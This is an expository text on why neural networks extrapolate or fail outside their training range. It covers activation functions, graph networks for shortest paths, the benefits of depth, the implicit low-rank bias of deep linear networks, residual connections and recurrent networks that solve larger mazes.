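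The guarantees by Madhow and Wang and by Yoshida and colleagues therefore assume that a sufficiently small network can express the true rule, or come close to it. To explain why ordinary training succeeds, we must also assume that gradient descent tends to find such a rule from the available examples. Both theorems measure error on inputs from the same distribution as the training data, so they don't limit a network's errors on inputs that this distribution never produces.

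## What decides a network's predictions outside the range of its training data?

Outside the range of its training data, a network's predictions continue in whatever way its activation function and built-in operations allow. A ReLU network's predictions continue in a straight line. Suppose a ReLU network with a single hidden layer learns y = x² from inputs between −1 and 1. The graph of each hidden unit consists of two straight pieces that meet at a bend. The network adds up multiples of these graphs, so its output can bend only where one of its units bends. Beyond the last bend, every unit is either zero or a straight line, so their sum is a straight line too.

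The parabola has height 1 and slope 2 at x = 1. A network that fits it well therefore continues beyond the training range with a slope near 2 and predicts about 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 at x = 3, where the true value is 9. The line 2x − 1 is below x² by (x − 1)², so the error grows from 4 at x = 3 to 100 at x = 11.

Adding training examples from the same range doesn't require a ReLU network to bend outside that range. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU networks with 12 hidden units on between 5 and 150 points of a parabola from −3 to 3. As the number of points grew, the error within that range fell from 0.40 to 0.05, while the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data also moved the bends to better places.

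### Plateaus and waves

Sigmoid and tanh units level off for large positive and negative inputs, so a network built from them predicts a constant far enough outside its training range. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (Kumar, 2025) compared these units with ReLU on the slow settling of a building's foundation. The true settlement after t years was 100(1 − e^(−t/2)) millimetres. Three networks, one for each type of unit, had two hidden layers of 32 units and were trained on 20 measurements from the first two years. All three fitted the measurements to within about 3 mm.

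For year 10, when the true settlement is 99.3 mm, the ReLU network predicted about 290 mm and the other two about 60 mm. A straight line continuing the true slope at year two would reach only about 210 mm. The ReLU network's last straight piece was steeper, probably because it also covered earlier months, when the foundation was settling faster.

GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use, approaches zero on one side and a straight line on the other. Rocha and colleagues found that a GELU network trained on a parabola usually doesn't flatten out on either side, because fitting the curve takes some units that face each way. In one network with 64 units, 34 grew to the right and 30 to the left, and the network's predictions had straight tails with slopes of 5.5 and −5.9. At x = 200, it predicted about 1,100, while the parabola reaches 40,000.

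A network whose last hidden layer is made of sine units adds up bounded waves, so its output keeps oscillating between fixed limits. This helps outside the training range only if the target function oscillates in the same way. Rocha and colleagues trained such a network on sin(x² + y²), using points between 1 and 2.2 from the origin. Its training loss was 6 to 116 times lower than a ReLU network's. At distances from 2.2 to 4, however, its error was 1.10 to 1.31, compared with 2.33 for the ReLU network. Always predicting zero would have been more accurate than either network, because the target stays between −1 and 1. The target oscillates faster with distance from the origin, and the sine network had fitted only the slower oscillations.

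These patterns apply mainly to networks that output an unrestricted number and don't normalise their layers. Normalisation limits the size of a network's internal values, and a classifier's probabilities can't exceed 1. Rocha and colleagues describe experiments by Kang and colleagues in which networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, drifted towards one default prediction as the inputs became less familiar.

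### How soon a ReLU network straightens

Along any line, a ReLU network's output has finitely many bends, so it must eventually become straight, but the last bend could in principle be far from the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a bound on how quickly the output straightens for networks with one hidden layer, in the infinitely wide limit where the tangent kernel stays fixed. Along a ray x = tv, where v is a direction and t is the distance from the origin, the slope of the output approaches a constant, and the difference between the two shrinks at least as fast as 1/t.

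A rough argument explains this rate. At the point tv, a unit's weighted sum is t(w·v) + b. When t is large, the first term determines whether the unit is on, except in units where |w·v| < |b|/t. With random weights, the share of these units falls in proportion to 1/t. Once almost no units are left to switch, the output changes at a nearly constant rate as t increases.

Xu and colleagues also tested ordinary ReLU networks in more than 2,000 combinations of task and training settings. They followed each network along 5,000 random directions and fitted a straight line to its predictions from the edge of the data outwards. In more than 96% of cases, the line explained over 99% of the variation (R² above 0.99). This test is less strict than it sounds, because even a straight line fitted to a parabola between x = 1 and x = 11 has an R² of about 0.96.

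Outside the training range, the networks failed on target functions that curve along rays from the origin, including quadratics, cosines and square roots. With suitable training settings, they succeeded on |x₁| + … + |x_d|, the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is straight along every such ray.

### When the straight continuation is right

Continuing in a straight line outside the training range gives correct predictions if the target is also linear there and the training data determine which line to follow. Suppose the true rule is y = x and all the training inputs are positive. A ReLU network can fit these examples equally well by computing y = |x|, which has the wrong sign for every negative input.

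Xu and colleagues found a condition that rules this out. If the examples come from a region with a connected part that includes points in every direction from the origin, a network in the same infinitely wide limit learns a linear rule y = β·x everywhere as the number of examples grows. A square around the origin is one such region. In d dimensions, 2d well-chosen examples are enough, one on each side of the origin along d perpendicular axes. In experiments with ordinary networks, errors were small when the data covered all directions and much larger when some coordinates were always positive or one coordinate never varied.

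Rocha and colleagues generalise this into two requirements. The network must be able to express the true rule exactly, and the data must show which of the rules it can express is the true one. A ReLU network trained on an interval around zero can extend |x| with almost no error, because the training data includes the function's only corner. The network could also express a sawtooth with 50 teeth, but examples from three teeth don't show where the other 47 are.

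The two requirements are necessary for an exact rule, but they don't guarantee that training finds it. Xu and colleagues also trained networks on |x| with data from both sides of zero, and with some settings of depth, width and learning rate, the networks failed to extend the function beyond the training range.

### Matching the network to the target

The activation function affects which rules a network can express. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, tanh networks extrapolated sums of tanh functions well but not other targets, and only when the training range was wide enough to include the regions where the tanh functions level off. Networks with the activation function σ(z) = z² and two layers of weights learned quadratic targets on inputs between −1 and 1 and extrapolated them to inputs between −5 and 5, but networks with four layers failed.

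Depth made the four-layer network more flexible inside the training range but far less reliable outside it. The network squares its values three times, so its output can contain powers up to x⁸. A leftover term of 0.001x⁸ adds at most 0.001 between −1 and 1, but at x = 5 it adds about 391 to a true value of 25.

Changing the inputs can have the same effect as changing the activation function. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units on sin(x) between −π and π, once with x as the input and once with sin x and cos x. Both versions had an error of 0.3% within the training range. Between π and 3π, the error was 155.9% with x and 0.3% with sin x and cos x. These percentages give the average error relative to the average size of the true values, so a network that always output zero would have an error of 100%.

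If the true function is instead the polynomial that resembles the sine between −π and π, a network given sine and cosine inputs has an error of 99.8%. A network trained on the polynomial with x as its input does no better. SINDy, a method that searches for a formula with few terms, recovers the polynomial exactly from the same kind of data. When the data comes from the sine, SINDy again fits a polynomial, and its error outside the range exceeds 9,999%.

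Suitable inputs don't guarantee that a network will extrapolate correctly. Kepler's third law relates a planet's orbital period T to its distance a from its star and the star's mass M, and in logarithms it is linear: log T = 1.5 log a − 0.5 log M + constant. Aguilar and colleagues fitted models to data on 1,881 planets close to their stars and predicted the periods of 481 more distant ones. With logarithms as inputs, linear regression had an error of 3.8%, and a neural network had an error of 60.9%. The network still had to extrapolate because logarithms, unlike sine and cosine, don't bring distant planets into the range of the training data.

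### A minimum in the right place

Xu and colleagues' best-known result concerns shortest paths. Suppose town S is 1 km from A and 4 km from B, and town T is 5 km from A and 1 km from B. The shortest route from S to T goes through B and has length min(1 + 5, 4 + 1) = 5 km. The Bellman-Ford algorithm repeats this step in rounds. In each round, for every town, it adds each neighbour's current distance from S to the length of the connecting road and keeps the smallest total. After k rounds, it has found the length of the shortest route from S to each town that uses at most k roads.

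A graph neural network works in similar rounds. It stores a list of numbers for each town, applies the same small MLP to each neighbour's numbers and the length of the connecting road, and combines the results. If it combines them by taking the minimum, the MLP only has to add the neighbour's distance to the road length, which is a linear rule that a ReLU network can extend to distances of any size.

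Most graph networks sum the results instead. If the MLP performed the same additions, T would receive 6 + 5 = 11, and the network would have to recover 5 from the total. A ReLU network that received both numbers as separate inputs could compute their minimum exactly, as 6 − max(0, 6 − 5). But the MLP processes one neighbour at a time, so it would have to encode each distance so that the smallest could be recovered from the total, for example as e^(−kd) with a large k. This function is curved, so a ReLU network can approximate it within its training range but not beyond.

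Xu and colleagues trained both kinds of network on 10,000 graphs with 20 to 40 nodes and road lengths from 1 to 5, then tested them on graphs with 50 to 70 nodes and lengths up to 10. The network that took minimums extrapolated well, but the one that summed did not. This choice mattered much less within the training range. Errors were also higher when the training graphs had very few or very many connections.

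*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* left open whether a network with the right operation would learn the exact algorithm. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, prove that it must, if it fits a few well-chosen examples closely enough. Their simplest network has five weights. With σ for ReLU, it computes one round as

σ(w · min[σ(pd + qℓ + b)] + c),

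where d is a neighbour's distance, ℓ is the length of the road, and the minimum runs over the neighbours. This matches a Bellman-Ford round if all three of w, p and q are positive, wp = wq = 1 and wb + c = 0. Eight training graphs with one or two roads each are enough to force the weights close to such values. If every training error is below 0.005, the answer on any graph of any size is within 10% of the true distance, plus 0.1.

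For several rounds and larger MLPs, the proof adds a penalty to the loss for each non-zero weight. Implementing Bellman-Ford takes the fewest non-zero weights that can fit the chosen examples, so a network whose penalised loss is close enough to the minimum must implement it. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) gives a similar guarantee with a penalty that suits gradient descent, using K + 1 training graphs for K rounds.

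Such a network gives correct answers even for routes longer than any label in its training data. This guarantee holds only when the minimum, the small training graphs and the penalty are used together.

### Approximate answers at a limited distance

From cases like these, Rocha and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if what it computes is structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. This is reasonable if answers have to be right at any distance from the training data, but too strict if they only need to be approximate at a limited distance, because smooth functions allow some extrapolation without an exact match.

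*Into the danger zone* calculates how smooth the target function must be. Suppose each input lies between −1 and 1 in training and between −ω and ω in testing, and let ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1). For the error to fall roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of examples, the target's smoothness must exceed ζ³ − 1 on a scale built from the paper's two smoothness parameters. Extending the range by 10% requires a smoothness of about 2.8, and doubling it requires about 51. The theorem for neural networks covers only tanh networks specially constructed to imitate polynomials. Ordinary networks showed a similar pattern in an experiment with a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing. Their error outside the training range fell steadily as the training data grew.

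Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, tested harder cases from physics. They trained models on one phase of a physical system and tested their predictions for another, such as a magnet's behavior below its critical temperature. The table gives the squared error in the unseen region divided by the variance of the true values there, so always predicting their average would score 1.

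| System | Polynomial regression | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet | 0.048 | 0.20 |
| Superconductor (laboratory measurements) | 0.038 | 0.11 |
| Electron coupled to crystal vibrations | 0.0033 | 0.30 |
| Mixture of two substances | 0.0014 | 0.32 |
| Fluid heated from below | 0.032 | 0.018 |

Polynomial regression and two kernel methods were more accurate than the MLP on four of the five systems. The exception was the fluid. Below a certain level of heating, its temperature profile does not depend on the heating, so the flat continuation of a tanh network is close to the truth. Even there, the MLP's error in locating the transition was 10.8%, compared with 5.0% for the polynomial.

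Three more elaborate networks did worse on the magnet than the plain MLP, and worse than always predicting the average. A network made of sine units scored 5.3, an MLP with sine waves of random frequency as inputs scored 4.2, and an MLP trained to respect the magnet's symmetry scored 1.8.

The magnet shows why a model can predict a phase absent from its training data. Its energy at temperature T and magnetisation m is ½(1 − 1.5/T)m² + (1.5/T)³m⁴/12, plus a constant. Above T = 1.5, the first term is positive and the energy has one lowest point, at m = 0. Below T = 1.5, the first term is negative and the energy has two lowest points, so the material becomes magnetic. The transition is sudden, but the coefficient of m² passes smoothly through zero, and its trend is already visible in the training data between T = 2 and T = 3.

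Wei and colleagues say the MLPs failed because they continue in straight or flat lines. A straight continuation alone can't explain the result for the magnet. The tangent to the coefficient of m² at T = 2 reaches zero at about T = 1.33, so a network that continued in a straight line with the right slope would still predict two lowest points, but at too low a temperature. The trained networks must also have had the wrong slope or flattened out.

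Polynomials extrapolate well only if their degree is low. If a model's error is a multiple of xᵏ, its mean square between 1 and 3 is (3^(2k+1) − 1)/2 times its mean square between −1 and 1. That factor is 13 for k = 1, 121 for k = 2 and 9,841 for k = 4. Wei and colleagues compute the largest such factor for all combinations of powers up to a chosen degree, which requires no labels from the unseen region. The calculation bounds the error only if the error is a polynomial of up to that degree, which is only approximately true for these systems. The researchers had reason from physical theory to expect that a low degree would suit at least the magnet, so the polynomials succeeded partly because of this prior knowledge.

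### Supplied by the designer or found in training?

In several of these successes, the researchers built in an operation that the task required, so one could object that they supplied the answer themselves. That is true of Aguilar and colleagues' sine example, where the network receives sin x as an input and only has to copy it. Xu and colleagues did something similar with bodies that move under gravity. Networks that received masses, positions and velocities extrapolated poorly to heavier or closer bodies. They did better when each pair of bodies came with the quantity m(x′ − x)/‖x′ − x‖³, where m is the mass of the other body and x′ its position. This quantity adds no information about the bodies, but it is Newton's law of gravity up to a constant.

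The minimum built into the graph network supplies less of the solution. The network still has to learn to add distances and road lengths with equal weight, which it doesn't do reliably when trained on unsuitable graphs. The same operation can also be used for any other task that requires finding a smallest value.

A related objection is made to programs that search for a rule in a hand-picked vocabulary. Rocha and colleagues reply that ordinary networks also have built-in assumptions, which are just less visible. But some assumptions supply much more of the answer than others. An input that contains Newton's law is useful in only one task, unlike ReLU, which is useful in thousands.

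Building known structure into a network also helps only where that structure applies. Rocha and colleagues trained networks to predict 1/r², which depends only on the distance r from a centre, and built in the fact that direction doesn't matter. The networks were as accurate in new directions as in familiar ones, but at new distances their error was 4.88, about twice that of ordinary networks. Supplying only part of the structure can even make predictions worse. In a test by Aguilar and colleagues with four interacting periodic inputs, networks given sine and cosine for only some of the inputs had larger errors than networks given them for none.

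It also matters whether knowledge enters through the architecture or the loss. An operation in the architecture applies to every input, but a penalty in the loss constrains the network only at the points where it is evaluated. Kumar trained a "physics-informed" network, whose loss penalises violations of a known equation at chosen points. The equation described a damped oscillation, and the points covered the first second. The network matched the true curve throughout that second but had lost the oscillation by the end of the next.

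Some evidence suggests that training can find structure on its own. *MINAR* (2026) traced which weights a trained graph network relies on and recovered the steps of the Bellman-Ford algorithm from them. In another network, it found a shortcut that nobody had designed, which used the shortest-path distance to carry out a different algorithm, breadth-first search. Both networks learned through training how to use a minimum operation that their designers had built in.

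A more general input encoding can also leave more of the function for the network to learn. *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values* (2025) reports that plain MLPs extended sine, triangle, sawtooth and square waves beyond the training range when each input was written as binary digits, but not when it was a single number. The digits don't specify the wave's shape or period. The method works only if the training range extends past the midpoint of the full scale, where the first digit changes from 0 to 1. This is probably because inputs further out are then new combinations of familiar digits. If the first digit were always 0 in training, the data would have the same kind of gap as in Marcus's experiment with even numbers.

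Training doesn't reliably find the right features even when the network can express them. Aguilar and colleagues gave sequence models a repeating pattern to continue. Three architectures had close to zero error beyond the training range when their inputs included the sine and cosine of the exact period. When the models had to learn the frequencies themselves, gradient descent often settled on wrong ones that fitted the training data.

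Examples from just outside the training range can help a modeller choose between candidate structures. In 300 trials with data from a sine, Aguilar and colleagues compared sine and cosine inputs, two sets of polynomial inputs and the raw number. Cross-validation within the range picked sine and cosine in 81% of trials and a polynomial in the rest. When they trained each candidate on the inner part of the data and scored it on a strip at the edge, sine and cosine scored best in every trial, but this still relied on the researchers including the right structure among the candidates.

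## What do depth and residual connections add?

Depth affects both what a network can compute with a given number of units and what it tends to learn. Researchers separate these effects by studying extreme cases. Some functions need few units in a deep network but a huge number in a shallow one. In some networks, extra layers don't let the network compute any new functions, but they still change the result of training.

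### Eight pieces from three tents

The tent function rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½, then falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1. Three ReLU units in two layers compute it exactly, as f(x) = σ(2σ(x) − 4σ(x − ½)). Its graph has two straight pieces between 0 and 1, and applying f to its own output doubles that number. As x goes from 0 to ½, the inner tent rises from 0 to 1, so the outer tent rises and falls once. As x goes from ½ to 1, the inner tent falls back to 0, so the outer tent rises and falls again. A third application gives eight pieces. Over three applications, an input of 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.4.

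Each application therefore uses three units and doubles the number of pieces. An extra ReLU unit in a single hidden layer adds at most one bend, and so at most one piece.

*Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) proves a theorem about this difference, using n = 2ᵏ evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. The tent function applied k times gets every label right. A function with t straight pieces gets at least a fraction (n − 4t)/(3n) of them wrong, because it cannot switch between the labels often enough. For k = 20, a network with 60 units in 40 layers fits all of the points, about a million. By this bound, a network with a single hidden layer of 131,000 units gets at least a sixth of them wrong.

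The advantage of depth continues beyond any fixed number of layers. Telgarsky (2016) proved in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* that for every k, some ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes a function that no network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units can closely approximate. For k = 20, the deep network has about 24,000 units, while a network with at most 20 layers would need more than a million to approximate the same function closely. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar result by Eldan and Shamir for functions of many inputs, where adding a second hidden layer can avoid an exponential increase in width.

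These theorems are about what a network can express. The 20-fold tent has slopes of about a million, and random ReLU networks almost never compute such jagged functions, however deep they are. Telgarsky acknowledges that the proof covers only a special family of functions. To find out which functions depth biases a network toward, we need a case where depth adds nothing to what the network can express.

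### Extra layers that add no new functions

Without activation functions, the layers multiply into a single matrix. If no layer is too narrow, the stack can compute exactly the same functions as one layer.

Suppose such a network has to complete a table whose rows are (1, 2) and (2, ?). Any number is consistent with the three known entries. A single layer has a separate weight for each entry. The weight for the missing entry doesn't affect the loss, so its gradient is zero and training leaves it at its starting value, near 0. With two or more layers, the entries share weights, so fitting the known entries also changes the missing one. Deeper networks tend towards 4, which makes the second row twice the first and gives the table rank one.

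Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, explain why. Any table is a sum of rank-one patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. With N layers, small steps and suitably matched starting weights, a singular value s changes at a rate proportional to N·s^(2 − 2/N), multiplied by how much the pattern would reduce the loss. For one layer, the first factor is always 1. For two layers it is 2s, so a pattern of strength 1 changes 100 times as fast as an equally useful pattern of strength 0.01. For three layers the ratio is about 460, and it approaches 10,000 as more layers are added. Patterns that become strong early therefore grow faster than the rest, and a few of them often fit the data before the others have grown.

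In experiments on random 100-by-100 tables of rank 5 or 10, networks with three or four layers filled in missing entries much more accurately than two-layer networks when few entries were known. When many entries were known, all of them did well. Results for three and four layers were almost the same. Smaller starting weights also strengthened the two-layer network's preference for low rank.

Gunasekar and colleagues had earlier conjectured that gradient descent on such products finds the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. In our small table, each candidate explanation predicts a different missing entry. Minimizing the sum of squared entries gives 0, minimizing the nuclear norm gives 1, and minimizing the rank gives 4. An entry of 1 produces singular values of 3 and 1, which add up to less than the rank-one table's only nonzero singular value,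 5. Arora and colleagues found that when few entries were known, their networks lowered an approximate measure of rank but ended with a higher nuclear norm.

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) proves that no other norm can explain the preference either. The proof uses the determinant, which for our table is 1 × ? − 2 × 2. With two or more layers, very small steps and matched starting weights, training never changes the determinant's sign. Common random starting weights make the determinant positive half the time, and the missing entry must then end at 4 or above, so it cannot end at 0 or 1.

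Their main counterexample is a table with rows (?, 1) and (1, 0), where ? is the missing entry. Every exact fit has a determinant of −1. If the determinant starts out positive, it stays positive throughout training, so the missing entry times the bottom-right entry must exceed the product of the other two, which approaches 1 as the fit improves. When the bottom-right entry has fallen to 0.01, the missing entry must be about 100 or more. As the loss goes to zero, the missing entry and every norm of the table go to infinity, while the table approaches rank one. A learner that minimised a norm would have kept the missing entry bounded.

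Razin and Cohen suggest that low rank describes the bias better. They found a similar tendency in tensor factorisation, which extends tables to more than two dimensions and corresponds to a certain non-linear network. Depth doesn't always change the bias, though. Arora and colleagues cite work showing that the bias is the same for any number of layers in linear networks that separate two classes with a single output. The preference for low rank also isn't entirely due to gradient descent, since Alexander and colleagues found that guessing the weights of a deep product also favours low-rank tables.

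### Learning a hierarchy from few examples

Low rank helps only if the data has low-rank structure. A broader explanation for why depth suits real data is that images and sentences are hierarchies, in which small parts form larger ones. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, using artificial data generated by the random hierarchy model.

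The model generates each input from its class label. In the simplest version, it replaces the label with one of m pairs of high-level symbols, then replaces each of those symbols with one of m pairs of lower-level symbols, and so on for L rounds. The result is a string of 2ᴸ symbols. The m pairs that can replace the same symbol are synonyms, and no pair can replace two different symbols. All these rules are chosen at random in advance. The network receives only the final strings and their labels, and has to predict the labels of new strings.

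A hierarchy with three levels, eight classes, eight symbols at each level and eight synonyms can produce any string of eight symbols, so there are 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Cagnetta and colleagues found that the training examples needed by networks with more layers than the hierarchy has levels number about the number of classes times mᴸ, where m is the number of synonyms and L is the number of levels. Here that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096. Networks with one hidden layer needed a fixed share of all possible inputs.

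A method that copies the labels of similar strings would do badly with 4,096 examples, because the closest training example to a new string usually differs from it in three of its eight symbols, and changing even one can change the class. The deep networks succeed by learning which pairs are synonyms. Once a network treats synonyms alike, it can handle each pair as a single symbol, which shortens the problem from eight symbols to four, then two, then one.

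Synonyms are detectable because they have the same statistical relationship to the class. The rules are random, so a pair of low-level symbols appears somewhat more often in some classes than in others. The required number of examples is roughly the number needed to distinguish these differences from chance. To check this, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much the output of the network's second layer changed. The change became small at about the number of training examples the network needed to start classifying new strings correctly.

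Depth alone was not enough, since deep networks in the lazy regime, where the kernel stays nearly fixed, did not learn efficiently even when their connections matched the hierarchy. In the regime that allows feature learning, both plain MLPs and convolutional networks succeeded, so the advantage doesn't depend on an architecture that groups neighbouring symbols.

There is less evidence about shallow networks. Cagnetta and colleagues varied the number of symbols in a hierarchy of only two levels, where the number of examples shallow networks needed grew as the fourth power of the number of symbols, compared with the third power for deep networks. The much larger gap for taller hierarchies assumes that shallow networks keep needing the same share of all inputs. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) still calls the separation between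 deep and shallow networks a conjecture. It also notes that a hierarchical function may be hard even for deep networks to learn unless the data meet suitable conditions. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, reports that diffusion models, a type of image generator, can learn hierarchical grammars efficiently, as classifiers do, from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with input length.

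### Why deeper plain networks trained worse

A network can benefit from depth only if gradient descent can train it. By 2015, engineers knew that adding layers to an image network eventually made it less accurate. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He et al., 2015) showed that overfitting was not the cause, because a plain 56-layer network had a higher error than a plain 20-layer one even on the CIFAR-10 training images.

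The deeper network could have matched the shallower one by copying its 20 layers and passing their output through the other 36 unchanged, but gradient descent didn't find this solution or one as good. He et al. thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely explanation, because their networks used batch normalisation and the gradients had healthy sizes. They suspected that it is hard to train a stack of non-linear layers to pass its input on unchanged.

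A residual connection makes it easy for layers to pass their input x on unchanged. The layers compute x + F(x), which equals x if the weights in F are zero. In the main comparison by Kaiming He and colleagues, the connections added no weights, so the plain and residual networks were the same size. On ImageNet, the plain network's error rose from 27.94% with 18 layers to 28.54% with 34, while the residual network's error fell from 27.88% to 25.03%. The researchers then trained residual networks with up to 152 layers, and a combination of several won the 2015 ImageNet classification competition. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) notes that residual connections are now a core part of both convolutional networks and transformers.

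### Many paths through one network

One explanation for why residual networks train well is that signals can take many routes through them. If three residual layers are linear, their output is (1 + F₃)(1 + F₂)(1 + F₁)x. Multiplying this out gives eight terms: x, which skips every layer; three terms that pass through one layer; three that pass through two; and one that passes through all three. With activation functions, the output no longer separates exactly into these terms, because F₂ acts on the sum x + F₁(x) as a whole, but the eight routes still exist.

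*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) introduced the view of a residual network as a collection of paths that pass through different subsets of its blocks. In a network with 54 residual blocks, about 96% of the 2⁵⁴ paths pass through between 20 and 34 of them. Gradients can reach early layers along the shorter paths, even if the longest ones carry almost no gradient. This view also fits the damage caused by deleting a block from a trained network, which *On residual network depth* (2025) describes as small in a residual network and catastrophic in a plain one. Deleting one of three residual blocks leaves four of the eight paths intact, while deleting a layer from a plain network breaks its only path.

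If a residual network relies mainly on its short paths, a wide, shallow one should be able to match a deep one. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) tested this on CIFAR-10 by putting several corrections side by side in each block. A 14-layer network with ten corrections per block had an error of 6.42%, compared with 6.37% for the better of two 110-layer residual networks with the same number of parameters. An eight-layer version had an error of 7.37%, so some depth was still useful. In *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, Littwin and Wolf (2016) found that the paths that matter are mostly shorter than half the network's depth at the start of training and become longer as it progresses.

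Short paths matter even more in transformers, because attention averages over positions. Suppose two positions hold the values 0 and 1, and each layer gives a position 75% of its own value and 25% of the other's. The gap between them halves at every layer and is about 0.001 after ten. Real attention weights depend on the values and even out as the positions become more alike, which makes the gap shrink faster. *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) proves that in a network of attention layers alone, the differences between positions shrink doubly exponentially with depth. At such a rate, a gap of 0.1 might fall to 0.001 and then to 0.000000001. All positions end up with the same values, so the table of values has rank one and the network can no longer tell words apart. Skip connections, or links that bypass layers, counteract this by carrying each position's own values past the averaging.

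### Do residual networks prefer smoother functions?

Residual connections keep the functions of untrained networks simple at any depth, so they might also bias trained networks toward smoother functions. Two analyses address this for infinitely wide ReLU networks, whose tangent kernel stays fixed during training.

*Why Do Deep Residual Networks Generalize Better than Deep Feedforward Networks?* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compares the kernels of residual and plain networks as depth goes to infinity. In this limit, the functions that the plain network's kernel favours become impossible to learn, but the residual network's kernel does not degenerate this way.

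Belfer, Geifman and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Analysis of the Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Residual Networks*, find less difference between networks with and without residual connections when depth is fixed. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the two kernels can build exactly the same set of functions. Both also favour low frequencies to a similar degree. With three input coordinates, once a pattern's frequency is high enough, doubling it makes the pattern take about eight times as long to learn in either network.

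As a plain network gets deeper, its kernel becomes "spiky", so that two inputs count as similar only if they are almost identical. Belfer and colleagues compare it to the Laplace kernel, exp(−c‖x − x′‖), in which a larger c makes a sharper spike. At a distance of 0.1, the similarity is about 0.90 for c = 1 and about 0.00005 for c = 100. With a spike this sharp, a training example has almost no influence on predictions for other inputs. A residual network's kernel can keep a stable shape as layers are added, but only if the corrections are weak enough relative to the skip connections. Otherwise, it becomes spiky too.

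In this theory, shallower networks without residual connections are already biased toward smooth functions, and residual connections mainly keep added depth from ruining that bias. The theory also leaves out feature learning, and deep networks failed on the random hierarchy model without it.

*On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) studies a preference for functions with a low bottleneck rank. This preference doesn't rely on a fixed kernel. A function's bottleneck rank is the smallest number of values that can carry all the information a network needs to compute it. For example, a function that depends only on the sum of its 100 inputs has a bottleneck rank of 1. In a very deep plain network, most layers just carry information forward, and each value they carry requires non-zero weights, so penalising large weights favours functions with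 a low bottleneck rank. The paper finds that this preference persists in deep non-linear residual networks with suitable settings, even though skip connections carry values forward without using any weights.

Another approach treats each layer of a residual network as a small step that moves the values along a continuous path. Adding layers divides the same path into finer steps, so their effect should level off. *On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks* (2026) reports that on three image datasets, accuracy on new images and the gap between training and test loss both approached fixed values as layers were added. This is good reason to expect extra residual layers to do little harm, but it doesn't explain why they would help.

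### Running the same layers for longer

All these networks have a depth fixed before training. A recurrent network can instead apply the same block of layers repeatedly, so its depth can be increased after training without adding weights. Telgarsky's construction shows that repetition can express the k-fold tent, which it computes by applying the same three units k times.

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues trained networks to draw the shortest path through mazes. They trained on 9 by 9 mazes and tested on 13 by 13 mazes, counting a solution only if every pixel was correct. The recurrent networks repeated one residual block of four layers. The comparison networks had the same design and depth but different weights in every block. At 44 layers, the recurrent networks solved 29.7% of the larger mazes and the comparison networks solved 22.5%. Recurrent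 networks trained with 20 repetitions solved about half, and running them for five more repetitions raised this to over 70%.

The networks also learned running parity, which is whether the number of 1s up to each position in a string of bits is odd. After training on 32-bit strings, recurrent networks with 40 layers solved 25% of 40-bit strings. With more repetitions of their layers, some recurrent networks solved over 90%. Their intermediate outputs settled from the start of the string to the end, much as a simple program would work through it.

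After too many repetitions, the network's answers got worse, a failure that Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call overthinking. To address it, they added a skip connection called recall, which gives the block a copy of the original problem at every repetition, so that errors in the intermediate features can't erase the problem. They also used progressive training, which runs the block a random number of times, treats the result as a new starting point, and trains the network to reach the solution within a random number of further repetitions. This keeps the network from learning behavior that depends on how many repetitions have already run.

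With both changes, networks trained with at most 30 repetitions on 9-by-9 mazes reliably solved 59-by-59 mazes. They also had a high success rate on 201-by-201 mazes, which have about 500 times the area of the training mazes. On the parity task, networks trained on 32-bit strings performed strongly on 512-bit strings.

The solution of a large maze has little to do with the nearest training maze. But any small patch of a large maze resembles patches of small ones, so much of the input is familiar at that scale. The block can apply the same local step everywhere, and the number of steps goes furthest beyond the training data. The graph networks that learn shortest paths extrapolate in a similar way. Intermediate features can still drift away from those that occurred in training, which would explain overthinking.

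More recent work finds that the architecture doesn't guarantee this result. In *DART*, Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026) trained networks with recall on 9-by-9 mazes and tested them on larger ones. They compared standard training with a new method that adds small random noise to the correct answers and trains a second network, a critic, to distinguish these noisy answers from the model's. The model then learns to produce answers that the critic rates highly.

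| Mazes solved | 13 by 13 | 31 by 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 99.9% | 73.9% |
| Progressive training | 99.1% | 75.0% |
| Training with a critic | 100.0% | 99.9% |

The runs behind the 73.9% average varied widely. One solved nearly all the 31-by-31 mazes, while another solved about 48%. Both had the same architecture and the same kind of training data, and both would have looked nearly perfect on 13-by-13 mazes. Apparently some runs learn a step that works over long distances, while others learn one that works only over short distances.

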